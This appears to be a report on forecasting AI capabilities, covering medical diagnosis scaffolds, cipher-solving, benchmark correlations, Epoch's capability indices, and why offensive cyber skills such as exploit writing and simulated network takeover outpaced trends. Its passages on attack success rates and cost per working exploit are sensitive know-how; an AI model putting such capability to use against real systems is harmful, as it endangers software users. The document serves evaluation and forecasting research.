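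The test cases imitate a consultation. The system starts with a short description of the patient and must ask questions or order tests to learn more. A separate model gives it only the findings it requests. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports results that Microsoft published in *Science*. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. In practice, a generalist would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist.

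Those figures combine the effects of the scaffold and the model inside it, but an earlier version of the study separates them. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori, Daswani and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on the journal cases with and without MAI-DxO. Alone, o3 was right 78.6% of the time and ordered about $7,850 of tests per case. With the scaffold, it was right 79.9% of the time and ordered about $2,400 of tests per case. Across models from different companies, the scaffold raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on average, so weaker models gained much more than o3 did.

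A strong model was nearly as accurate at diagnosis without the medical engineering as with it. The engineering mainly stopped the model from ordering too many tests.

### Old ciphers

Hardly anyone would pay for a model that can read coded letters from 1809, so AI companies have less commercial reason to train for that than for security or medicine. Yet in the autumn of 2026, people using general models solved dozens of historical ciphers, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers*. Using GPT-6 Astra, an engineer named Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September.

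The work suits a general model because a solution largely proves itself. In the simplest kind of cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, but most of them turn the message into nonsense. The mathematician Claude Shannon worked out in 1949 how much text it takes before only one key is likely to produce readable language. For English it is roughly

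log₂(26!) / (log₂ 26 − 1.5) ≈ 88 / 3.2 ≈ 28 letters

where 1.5 is an estimate of the information, in bits, that each letter of ordinary English carries. Military and diplomatic ciphers often used hundreds of numbers for letters, syllables and whole words, so they need far more text. The principle is the same, though. A model can guess part of the key, write a program to test the guess, and see whether old French comes out. That takes programming, patience and a knowledge of how people wrote at the time, all of which general training supplies.

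These ciphers stayed on the list even though specialised code-breaking programs had existed for years. This doesn't prove the general models were better code-breakers, since many of the letters may have had little attention from anyone with the right software and languages. A model that works on an obscure letter for six hours gives it that attention.

It is also too soon to say that Astra learned this skill without targeted training. Simple ciphers are standard in security competitions, and they would suit reinforcement learning very well because a developer can generate endless practice puzzles with answers that a program can check. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Astra had such practice. OpenAI probably didn't train it on Napoleonic letters, but it could have used similar puzzles.

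### Proteins and weather

Purpose-built systems are still well ahead in some fields. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its components. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in a blind competition, which is less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best entry. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and its design builds in facts about geometry.

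*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a system that learned from 39 years of weather records. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

Much of this lead comes from the data. GraphCast divides the world into about a million points and tracks 227 quantities at each, so a single snapshot of the weather contains about 236 million numbers, too many to fit in a language model that accepts a million tokens. The web has plenty of writing about weather and proteins, but knowing what people write about a storm is little help in calculating where it will go. Speed also matters, because a forecast loses much of its value if a model takes a day to reason through it.

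Whether a model can check its own answers also matters. A general model can retry a cipher or an exploit until something works, but checking a predicted protein shape takes laboratory work. A system trained on thousands of earlier measurements has in effect already had its guesses corrected by that work. The same advantage let a simple statistical formula, fitted to onepot AI's own laboratory results, beat nearly every language model at predicting whether reactions would work.

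On this account, a purpose-built system should keep its lead where the useful information is in large archives of measurements or in private records, rather than in text. Medicine and finance also have such records, so a general model might be unable to match a specialist one trained on a hospital's scans or a bank's transactions, even though fine-tuning on medical text has mostly been disappointing.

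A general model can still use these systems without matching them. It can run AlphaFold as a tool, as ChemCrow did with chemistry software. It can also build a small specialist model of its own, as Mythos 5 in effect did with the RNA measurements from Dyno Therapeutics.

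## Can general benchmark scores predict specialist skill?

AlphaFold's developers built it to predict protein structures, so they knew what to measure. People can use a general-purpose model in thousands of fields, too many for any developer to test. If general benchmark scores predicted skill in the untested fields, fewer skills would surprise developers. Whether the scores can predict it depends on how strongly skills in different fields correlate, and on the reasons they correlate.

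### Scores that rise and fall together

A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks in pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and everything else. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a mathematics score predicts a coding score nearly as well as another coding score does. Some pairs had only about five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

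*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) examined 591 models from a public repository, after removing thousands of near-copies. All the correlations between its twelve tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The average for tests of human mental ability is about 0.45 to 0.50.

A model's score in one specialist subject could sometimes closely predict its score in another. A score for health knowledge, from questions on subjects such as genetics and clinical medicine, had a correlation of 0.98 with a score for international law, business ethics and philosophy. The health score was less closely related to the score on one set of elementary mathematics questions (0.59), though that set had only 41 questions, which made its score noisier.

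### Reducing a table of scores

Researchers often summarise such results with principal component analysis. The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, with the overall size of the weights fixed. Each later component is the weighted sum that spreads them out the most while being uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Each component accounts for a share of the variance, a measure of how much the scores differ between models.

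If the benchmarks all have the same spread, and every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share is

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K

A single number per model can explain only 8% of the variance in scores across twelve unrelated benchmarks, but 75% if every pair of benchmarks has a correlation of 0.73.

Factor analysis, a related method, tries to separate what the tests have in common from what is specific to each. Ilić and Gignac used it and found a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in models' scores, compared with 40% to 50% in humans. Part of the difference may come from the testing conditions. Many tests had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable, and models don't get tired. The tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full set of human tests, because none measured spatial ability.

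Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found a less uniform pattern across 29 models and 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They needed three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word), and which together explained 82% of the variance. The sample was small for this kind of analysis and the statistical fit was poor.

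Larger models tended to be better on all three factors. The most useful result is that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling, a trade-off that a single score would hide.

Creative work may be another partial exception. *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested 83 models on six kinds of creative task, and one component explained 81.5% of the variance in their scores. A common factor remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy on a set of letter puzzles. But one puzzle test is a weak measure of general ability, so the creative factor may still overlap considerably with general ability.

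### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) expresses general ability as one number for each model. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 benchmarks. A plain average would be misleading, because old models never took the newest tests and nobody bothers to run new models on the oldest ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on the same scale:

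predicted score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that controls how quickly the score rises with capability. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions has a low α, because scores on it rise gradually. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual scores. Only the distances between models matter, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

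On an invented benchmark with α = 0.1 and D = 155, a model at 150 has a predicted score of 1 / (1 + exp(0.5)), or about 38%, and a model at 160 has a predicted score of about 62%. Going from 180 to 190 raises the prediction only from 92% to 97%, which is why a benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explained an average of 81% of the differences between models. They had fitted it to those same scores, so the 81% measures how well one number summarises known results rather than how well it forecasts new ones.

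Ho and colleagues also ran a test closer to a forecast, using METR's estimates of how long a task, measured in human working time, a model can complete. They fitted the relation between their index and these estimates on about 60% of the models, then checked it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks that had enough data. Combining many tests evidently removes some of the noise in each.

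### From an index to a residual

Ho and colleagues accept that no single number can fully describe a model's abilities. The rest can be seen in the residual, which is a model's actual result minus its predicted one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above its prediction on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Several Claude models scored below theirs on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text, while Google's Gemini models scored above theirs. The researchers treat these differences as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things.

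A single residual might be luck or a quirk of one test. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a steadier measure, which recalculates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one field while keeping every benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed.

Suppose a model with a general ECI of 155 scores 70% on the invented benchmark, where the formula predicts 50%. The residual is 20 percentage points, and the formula would predict a score of 70% for a model with a capability of about 163. On a second benchmark in the same field, with the same slope and a difficulty of 165, the model scores 46% against a predicted 27%, which also corresponds to a capability of about 163. The model's index for the field would then be 163, eight points above its general ECI. Expressing the gap in capability points makes it comparable across benchmarks of different difficulty.

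The method can't show that a whole field is advancing unusually fast. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the models' scores, so if every model improved at mathematics twice as fast as at everything else, the fit would give the mathematics benchmarks steeper slopes and no model would stand out. Epoch AI warns that all its field indices rise at the same overall pace by construction. The indices can still show a sudden jump by one model, or a company whose models go from below expectations in a field to above them.

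The mathematics and software indices use benchmarks that are already part of the ECI, so Epoch AI could hold those benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed. The ECI includes almost no security tests, so for the Cyber ECI Epoch AI refitted the index with 34 additional security benchmarks, then recalculated each model's capability from the security tests alone. The general score that Epoch AI shows next to it still comes from the original fit, so a small gap between the two scores could reflect the different calculations rather than the model. Mythos Preview's departure from the trend was too large to explain this way.

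A general ECI therefore contains almost no direct information about security. It predicts security skill only to the extent that security skill correlates with other skills.

### Forecasting hard tasks from easy ones

Researchers also want to predict how well a model will do on a difficult task before testing it. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the computing power used in training, but fitting one means training the same design at several sizes, which few researchers can afford. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) fitted theirs using published models instead.

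They collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families, a family being one design trained at several sizes. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. The researchers interpreted these as general ability, reasoning and programming. With a single ability, their method comes down to two equations:

ability ≈ θ · log(training compute) + ν

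log-odds of an error on the hard task ≈ β · ability + a

The values of θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more ability out of the same computing power. The values of β and a depend only on the task, so a weak model from any developer can help fit the task's curve.

Ruan and colleagues used only models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, in which a model must act over many steps. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. They also found that several abilities reputed to appear suddenly followed a smooth curve, which they could predict from models smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

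But the prediction requires weaker models' results on the hard task, because β and a can't be estimated without them. The method could have helped to forecast exploit writing if somebody had already built a suitable test and older models had made measurable progress on it. It offers little help in a field that nobody has thought to test.

### Predicting a benchmark left out of the data

Several studies from 2026 hid some results and tried to predict them from the others. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether tests of professional work and tool use measure anything that other benchmarks miss. The data came from a public leaderboard with 421 model configurations, counting the same model at two reasoning settings as two configurations. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

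Zhu hid each of four "economic" benchmarks in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between configurations. Three factors explained 81%, while release timing and scale alone explained 46%. The small gain from using three factors disappeared with prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods made larger errors overall.

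A prediction that explains 77% of the variance in scores still has a typical error of √(1 − 0.77), or about 0.48, of the standard deviation between models. If scores in a field have a standard deviation of 15 points, the prediction will typically miss by about seven. That is accurate enough to pick the better of two very different models or to decide which fields to test first, but too rough to tell whether a particular model has just become able to do something dangerous.

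The eleven predictors also included the other three economic tests, which were the most similar to the hidden benchmark. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four together would have been a sharper test. So the 77% probably overstates how well general scores would predict performance in an unfamiliar field.

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) tested whether short, cheap questions can substitute for expensive agent tests. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected the 100 questions from 19 ordinary benchmarks on which models' results best tracked their agent scores. They then predicted each of 14 models' agent scores using data from the other 13.

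| Agent benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Picked the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that need tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs described partly with images) | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests for software) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |

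The questions cost roughly a hundredth as much as running enough of the agent benchmark to get an equally good estimate. But the estimates for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error and the least accurate ranking of models, which suggests that the models' scores were close together. If so, the small error is less impressive, because guessing the average score would also come close.

Of the 100 questions chosen to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, 65 involved images, although the benchmark is text only. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separated the strongest models most sharply, while most models could already do the basic coding ones. The prediction works because the models that were good at visual puzzles were also good at repairing software. A developer that trained heavily for one skill and not the other could break that link. Song and colleagues also warn that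 errors may grow for models unlike the 14 they used.

### Reading solutions instead of scores

A benchmark on which every strong model gets full marks can still contain useful information. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes how to extract it from transcripts, the full records of how models solved each problem. A judge model reads two correct solutions to the same easy problem and picks the one that seems to come from the more capable model. The researchers used many such verdicts to predict how well each model would do on harder problems. They then tested whether transcripts from one field could predict ability in another, measuring squared error on a common ability scale. The last row shows the error from assuming that every new model matches the average of earlier ones.

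| Source of the prediction | Error for coding | Error for security |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts from the same field | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Security transcripts (for coding) or coding transcripts (for security) | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Science transcripts | 1.59 | 0.94 |
| Mathematics transcripts | 2.52 | 1.16 |
| Average of earlier models | 2.14 | 1.39 |

Mathematics and science transcripts did not predict coding or security skill significantly better than the average of earlier models did. However, coding and security transcripts predicted mathematics and science skill about as well as those fields' own transcripts did.

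One likely reason is that coding and security tasks show more of what a model can do, because their transcripts include commands, error messages and attempts to recover as well as reasoning. When the researchers hid the use of tools, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.79 in security but didn't change in coding, so tools are only part of the explanation. The study covered 16 recent models. It did not compare long tasks with short questions within a single field, so the difference could also come from the subjects themselves.

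This is consistent with the correlation of 0.68 that Epoch AI found between fields. A mathematics score might still be related to a security score even if a judge learns little about security from reading correct mathematics. The result also suggests that evidence from long practical tasks predicts skill in other fields better than evidence from exams does. That fits the uneven record in biology, where models outscored virologists on written questions long before anyone could show that they made novices much better at laboratory work.

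The method also failed seriously in one case, when judges calibrated on models from late 2024 badly underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025. In mathematics, the average squared error was 6.20 for five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models released in the same months. Hiding the reasoning text only about halved the error. The reasoning models' training had changed how their visible work related to their ability.

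### Why release dates inflate correlations

General benchmark scores can correlate with specialist skill because newer models are better at nearly everything, so the correlation may be much weaker among models of similar age. In the same way, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have bigger feet and know more words, but the correlation mostly disappears within a single class.

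Suppose scores in two fields both rise by 10 points a year. Each model also has its own strengths, which add a random amount to each score with a standard deviation of 8 points, and its strength in one field has nothing to do with its strength in the other. If models come out evenly over a period of w years, the correlation between the two fields is

r = T / (T + 8²), with T = (10w)² / 12

In this example, the correlation between the two skills is 0.82 over six years but 0.12 over one year. The skills are connected only in that developers improved both at the same time.

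Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. METR's results cover models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would rank models that far apart in the same order. Rankings could differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compared models from different periods on four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models have become more specialised. However, the groups contained only eight and four models, and Krakauer calls the findings provisional.

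Zhu adjusted for release date by subtracting from each score the part that the date could predict. The first factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks then fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range ran from a small increase to a fall of 33 points, so the size of the effect is unclear. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) found a similar problem with model size. The dominant factor in a large set of open models seemed to be mostly a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns also predicted held-out tests more accurately by modelling size separately from ability.

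Some of the general factor is therefore a shared upward trend. Subtracting the trend also removes real progress, so whether to subtract it depends on the purpose. Someone forecasting how next year's models will perform needs the trend, but it doesn't help a regulator compare three models released in the same month.

### One deep ability or many trained together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once and the scores rise together.

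Benchmark scores could correlate across fields because models have one deep ability, or because developers worked on many separate abilities at once. Existing benchmark results would look much the same either way. If there is one deep ability, a general score should predict skill even in a field that no developer has considered. If the abilities are separate, the correlations give no evidence about fields that developers ignored.

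Epoch AI sees a little evidence for the contingent view in the variation in scores that general ability does not explain. In its data, the first component, which reflects general ability, explained about half the variance. The second was only barely larger than random data would produce, but it had a recognisable pattern, with positive weights on tests of office work and computer use and negative weights on tests of video, visual perception and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agent work, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. If one ability governed everything, that focus should have raised their mathematics scores just as much.

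A middle possibility is that tests draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Krakauer notes that psychologists have known since 1916 that such overlap can produce a general factor without any single ability behind it. If two tasks each depend equally on 100 small, independent skills and share 70 of them, the correlation between the tasks will be 0.70. This explanation fits what is known about how models learn better than either extreme does. General scores would then predict a specialist skill well when it consists mostly of common parts, and badly when it depends on something rare, such as knowing the right catalyst for a reaction.

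Training experiments also suggest that skills in different fields are partly linked. In experiments by Cheng, Hao and colleagues, reinforcement learning in one field improved performance in mathematics, code and science but barely helped with logic puzzles, which a single deep ability would also have improved. Claude Opus 5 became much better at writing exploits than Opus 4.8, reportedly without training on any security tasks, which would not have happened if the skills were unrelated.

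Epoch AI suggests testing whether scores on an uncontaminated benchmark of an unusual task follow general ability. This is hard because outsiders can't tell what is unusual for a model whose training is secret. People also pay more attention to benchmarks on which the best models do badly, so well-known benchmarks are not a fair sample.

A good version of the test would use a skill that few customers pay for, such as solving a particular family of historical ciphers, and models that several companies released within a few months of each other. The researchers would publish the questions they planned to count before seeing any results. If the general index still ranked the models correctly on that skill, release date could not be the reason. The main obstacle is that companies rarely release many more than a dozen leading models within a few months, and with only a dozen, a correlation has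 to exceed about 0.58 to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

An experiment would need fewer models. A company that builds the largest models could repeat on them the single-field training that Cheng, Hao and colleagues did on small ones, and include fields such as security and virology that are missing from most general indices.

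## Why do some specialist skills arrive ahead of forecast?

Researchers usually forecast a skill by extending a line through the results of past models. The best recent test comes from computer security. On the Cyber ECI, the security version of its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the line (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

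Models may really have improved faster than before. But the trend line could also have been a poor forecast, or earlier tests may have understated what models could do.

### How far above the line?

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to security scores against release dates, starting in early 2025. A model's lead is its distance above that line, converted into time:

lead in months = (model's score − line's value on its release date) / points the line gains per month

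In April 2026, Mythos Preview reached a score that the trend line projected for about November 2026, with an interval from July 2026 to May 2027. Extending the line would therefore have correctly predicted that a model would reach this score, but the predicted date would have been about seven months late.

Neither interval includes zero, so noise in the tests is unlikely to explain all of either lead. However, Epoch AI does not explain how it calculated the intervals. If they cover only uncertainty in the scores and the trend line, they leave out the usual scatter of models around that line, and some models will always come out a few months early. Even among 20 models that were truly on trend, one on average would have a 90% interval entirely above the line by chance, and people pay most attention to the models that stand out. The calculation also assumes that the trend is straight, so it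 can't distinguish a one-off jump from the start of a steeper trend.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 also exceeded AISI's trend for the length of security tasks, a separate measure that makes a fluke less likely. They did so even though AISI had already cut its estimate of the doubling time from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Leaving out any single model only moved the second estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* ranks the two models' advances among the largest AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023.

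Later models do not appear to have returned to the earlier trend. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview, and AISI described the Astra models' success on Zero Energy as a rapid advance since April. That range is too new to have a trend, so the result can't be converted into months. The best downloadable model, GLM-5.3, matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier on the same Cyber ECI, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

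General ability has since risen above its own trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the general index, higher than the trend for reasoning models before GPT-6 Astra would have predicted. If general scores also jump, there is less need for an explanation specific to security when security scores jump.

### When the scoring makes the jump

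Wei and colleagues' list of sudden abilities prompted an influential objection. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance that the whole answer is right = p^L

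expected number of wrong tokens = L · (1 − p)

As p, the chance of getting each token right, improves steadily, the expected number of wrong tokens falls in a straight line, while the chance of getting every token right stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply, as in the eight-step task discussed earlier. When the researchers rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. More than 92% of the abilities that others had reported as emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. The researchers also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

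AISI measures attempts on its simulated network, The Last Ones, by both the average number of steps completed and how often the model takes over the whole network. Mythos Preview averaged only six more steps than Opus 4.6, but it achieved a complete takeover in three in ten attempts, compared with none for Opus 4.6.

Scoring doesn't explain the whole lead on the Cyber ECI, however. Epoch AI attributes much of the rise to four sources, two of which give partial credit. For ExploitBench, it used the average share of 16 capabilities that a model gained on the way to running its own code, and for AISI's ranges, the average number of steps completed. The other two, ExploitGym and Anthropic's smart contract test, count only complete successes. The index also fits a separate slope to each benchmark, which should remove some of the exaggeration from harsh scoring.

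Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed that a harsh score can create the appearance of a jump, but they did not rule out real ones. Some abrupt changes are real, such as when Michaud and colleagues' small networks learned their puzzles.

Even an all-or-nothing score can reveal gradual progress if researchers run enough attempts. If a model succeeds once in 200 attempts on average, it will fail all ten attempts in a ten-attempt test about 95% of the time, and the evaluators will report zero. In 600 attempts, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Opus 4.6's two successes in the Firefox experiment were a small sign of such progress.

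For an attacker, though, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. Somebody who completes 31 of 32 steps may still not control the network. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the average cost of a success is

cost per success = c / p

AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. At that price, each success costs $8,500 if 1% of runs succeed and about $280 if 30% do. Even if the success rate rose smoothly from 1% to 30%, an attack on a target worth $1,000 would go from losing money to making it. By the autumn, attacks on some real software cost about that much. Bogaart and colleagues report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of Firefox, at about $1,000 each, by studying fixes that had not yet reached users.

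A sudden rise in how often a model completes whole tasks can come from steady progress and still change what people can do with the model. Giving partial credit in tests warns evaluators that a dangerous skill is developing before complete successes show that the model has it.

### Why the loss is easier to forecast than the task

Forecasters can predict a model's general loss well, but they often can't use it to accurately predict the model's performance on a particular task.

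One reason is that scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve such tests. The log probability that a model gave to the correct answer followed model size and training fairly closely. That relationship weakened at each step in calculating the final score from the log probability, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the specific wrong answers.

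For example, suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, with the remainder spread over other text. A larger model doubles the right answer's probability to 4% but raises the wrong answer's to 5%, so it now picks the wrong one. Anyone forecasting the score would have to forecast the wrong answers' probabilities as well.

This is a good explanation for erratic results on exams, including multiple-choice tests of hazardous chemistry and biology. It has little bearing on writing exploits, because the model has no list of answers to choose from.

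Tasks without that problem can also be hard to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed published results on 46 tasks and found that performance scaled predictably in only 39% of them. On the others, it was too noisy, followed a different curve, or got worse as the models improved. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could change the pattern completely. The study mostly covered short language tasks and fairly small models, so the 39% is not an estimate of how often security forecasts will succeed. But it does mean that a good fit on one task is weak evidence that the same method will work on another.

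Fine-tuning may give earlier warning that a skill is about to appear. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on tasks they were too weak to do from a prompt. The fine-tuned models started to succeed at a smaller size than ordinary ones, and with more training examples that size fell further. The researchers fitted a curve to this trend to estimate the size at which models would succeed with almost no fine-tuning. On four standard tests, including one of school mathematics, they could in some cases predict whether a model trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

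A fourfold increase gives limited notice. The method also needs training examples of the skill, so it works only for skills somebody has already thought of. Researchers could have used it for exploit writing, and OpenAI's security models suggest that it might have worked. In June 2026, the fine-tuned GPT-5.5-Cyber was well ahead of the general GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym. To confirm this, researchers would have to check that a later general model reached the same level on an unchanged version of the test.

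All these forecasts start from pretraining, but much recent progress has come after it. In *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, Iozzo compared GLM-5 with GLM-5.1, which has the same base model but different post-training. GLM-5.1 matched Anthropic's Opus at finding bugs across the tests, but GLM-5 did not. A forecast based on the computing power used in pretraining would have predicted no difference between them. AISI similarly warns, based on the two versions of Mythos Preview, that a notable jump can happen without a new model release.

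### How much computing power a test allows

A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, issues commands and reads the results. Evaluators usually stop it after a fixed number of tokens to limit the cost, so a model can fail because it ran out of tokens. Until late 2025 this seldom mattered much, because most models got stuck or lost track of their work long before reaching the limit.

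AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which AISI and Irregular gave older and newer models much larger token budgets than usual, with software that condensed earlier work to fit the model's input. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. The average run at the largest budget cost around $10, so the expense comes mainly from repeating many tasks many times.

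AISI then recalculated its time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. Lyptus Research, an AI safety company, made a similar calculation for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus's study involved ten professional security experts and found that time horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives Lyptus's results with the larger budget.

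| Models tested | Required success rate | Horizon with smaller budget | Horizon with larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models (AISI) | 80% | about 2 hours at 2.5M tokens | about 14 hours at 50M |
| One recent model (AISI) | 80% | about 40 minutes at 2.5M | about 4 hours at 50M |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (Lyptus) | 50% | 3.1 hours at 2M | 10.5 hours at 10M |

Lyptus reran only the tasks that the model had failed, so part of the increase it reports may come from the second attempt. A model that succeeds at a task half the time will succeed 75% of the time if it gets one retry after each failure, even on the same budget. Lyptus still treats its results as lower bounds, because more tokens might have raised them further.

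Larger token budgets matter most for long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the number of tokens a model needs rises roughly in proportion to how long the task takes a person, in both security and software engineering. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so every model, including Mythos Preview, would have failed to finish it in a test capped at 10 million. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving even at 100 million tokens.

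A larger token budget lengthens newer models' horizons by a greater factor than older models', so the budget used in testing affects forecasts of the pace. Among models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the smaller budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the larger one. A forecast based on the smaller budget would start too low and fall further behind every month.

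A forecast can be far too low because of its starting level, even when its growth rate is about right. Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated that the best models of mid-2025 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people six minutes, and that this task length was doubling about every five months. That trend gives about 18 minutes for February 2026. Lyptus measured roughly three hours for models released that month, even on its smaller budget. The two studies found nearly the same growth rate, but extending Lyptus's trend back to mid-2025 gives about 70 minutes, some twelve times Peters's estimate. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, names single-shot testing as one limitation of the earlier estimate. Differences in the tasks and in the estimates of human working time may also explain some of the gap.

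Better tools and scaffolds can also reveal more of a model's ability. Iozzo found that a good scaffold closed most of the gap in bug-finding between downloadable models and Opus. AISI couldn't say precisely how much of its own result came from the scaffold, but the models must account for part of the difference, because new models made better use of long budgets than old ones given the same type of scaffold.

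Researchers disagree about how long performance keeps improving as the inference budget grows. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models on simulated networks and found that they kept improving up to the largest budget tested. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds diminishing returns and a plateau for models from every release period it covers. It also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a recent model attempting a 32-step attack may plateau only at a budget larger than any AISI has tested.

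The benefit of extra computing power also depends on the field. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model AISI tested levelled off within its usual computing budget. AISI suggests that extra computing power helps most where a model can check its work, for example by running an exploit, and little where feedback is weak. If so, a test with little computing power is much more likely to badly understate a model's skill in computer security than in giving health advice.

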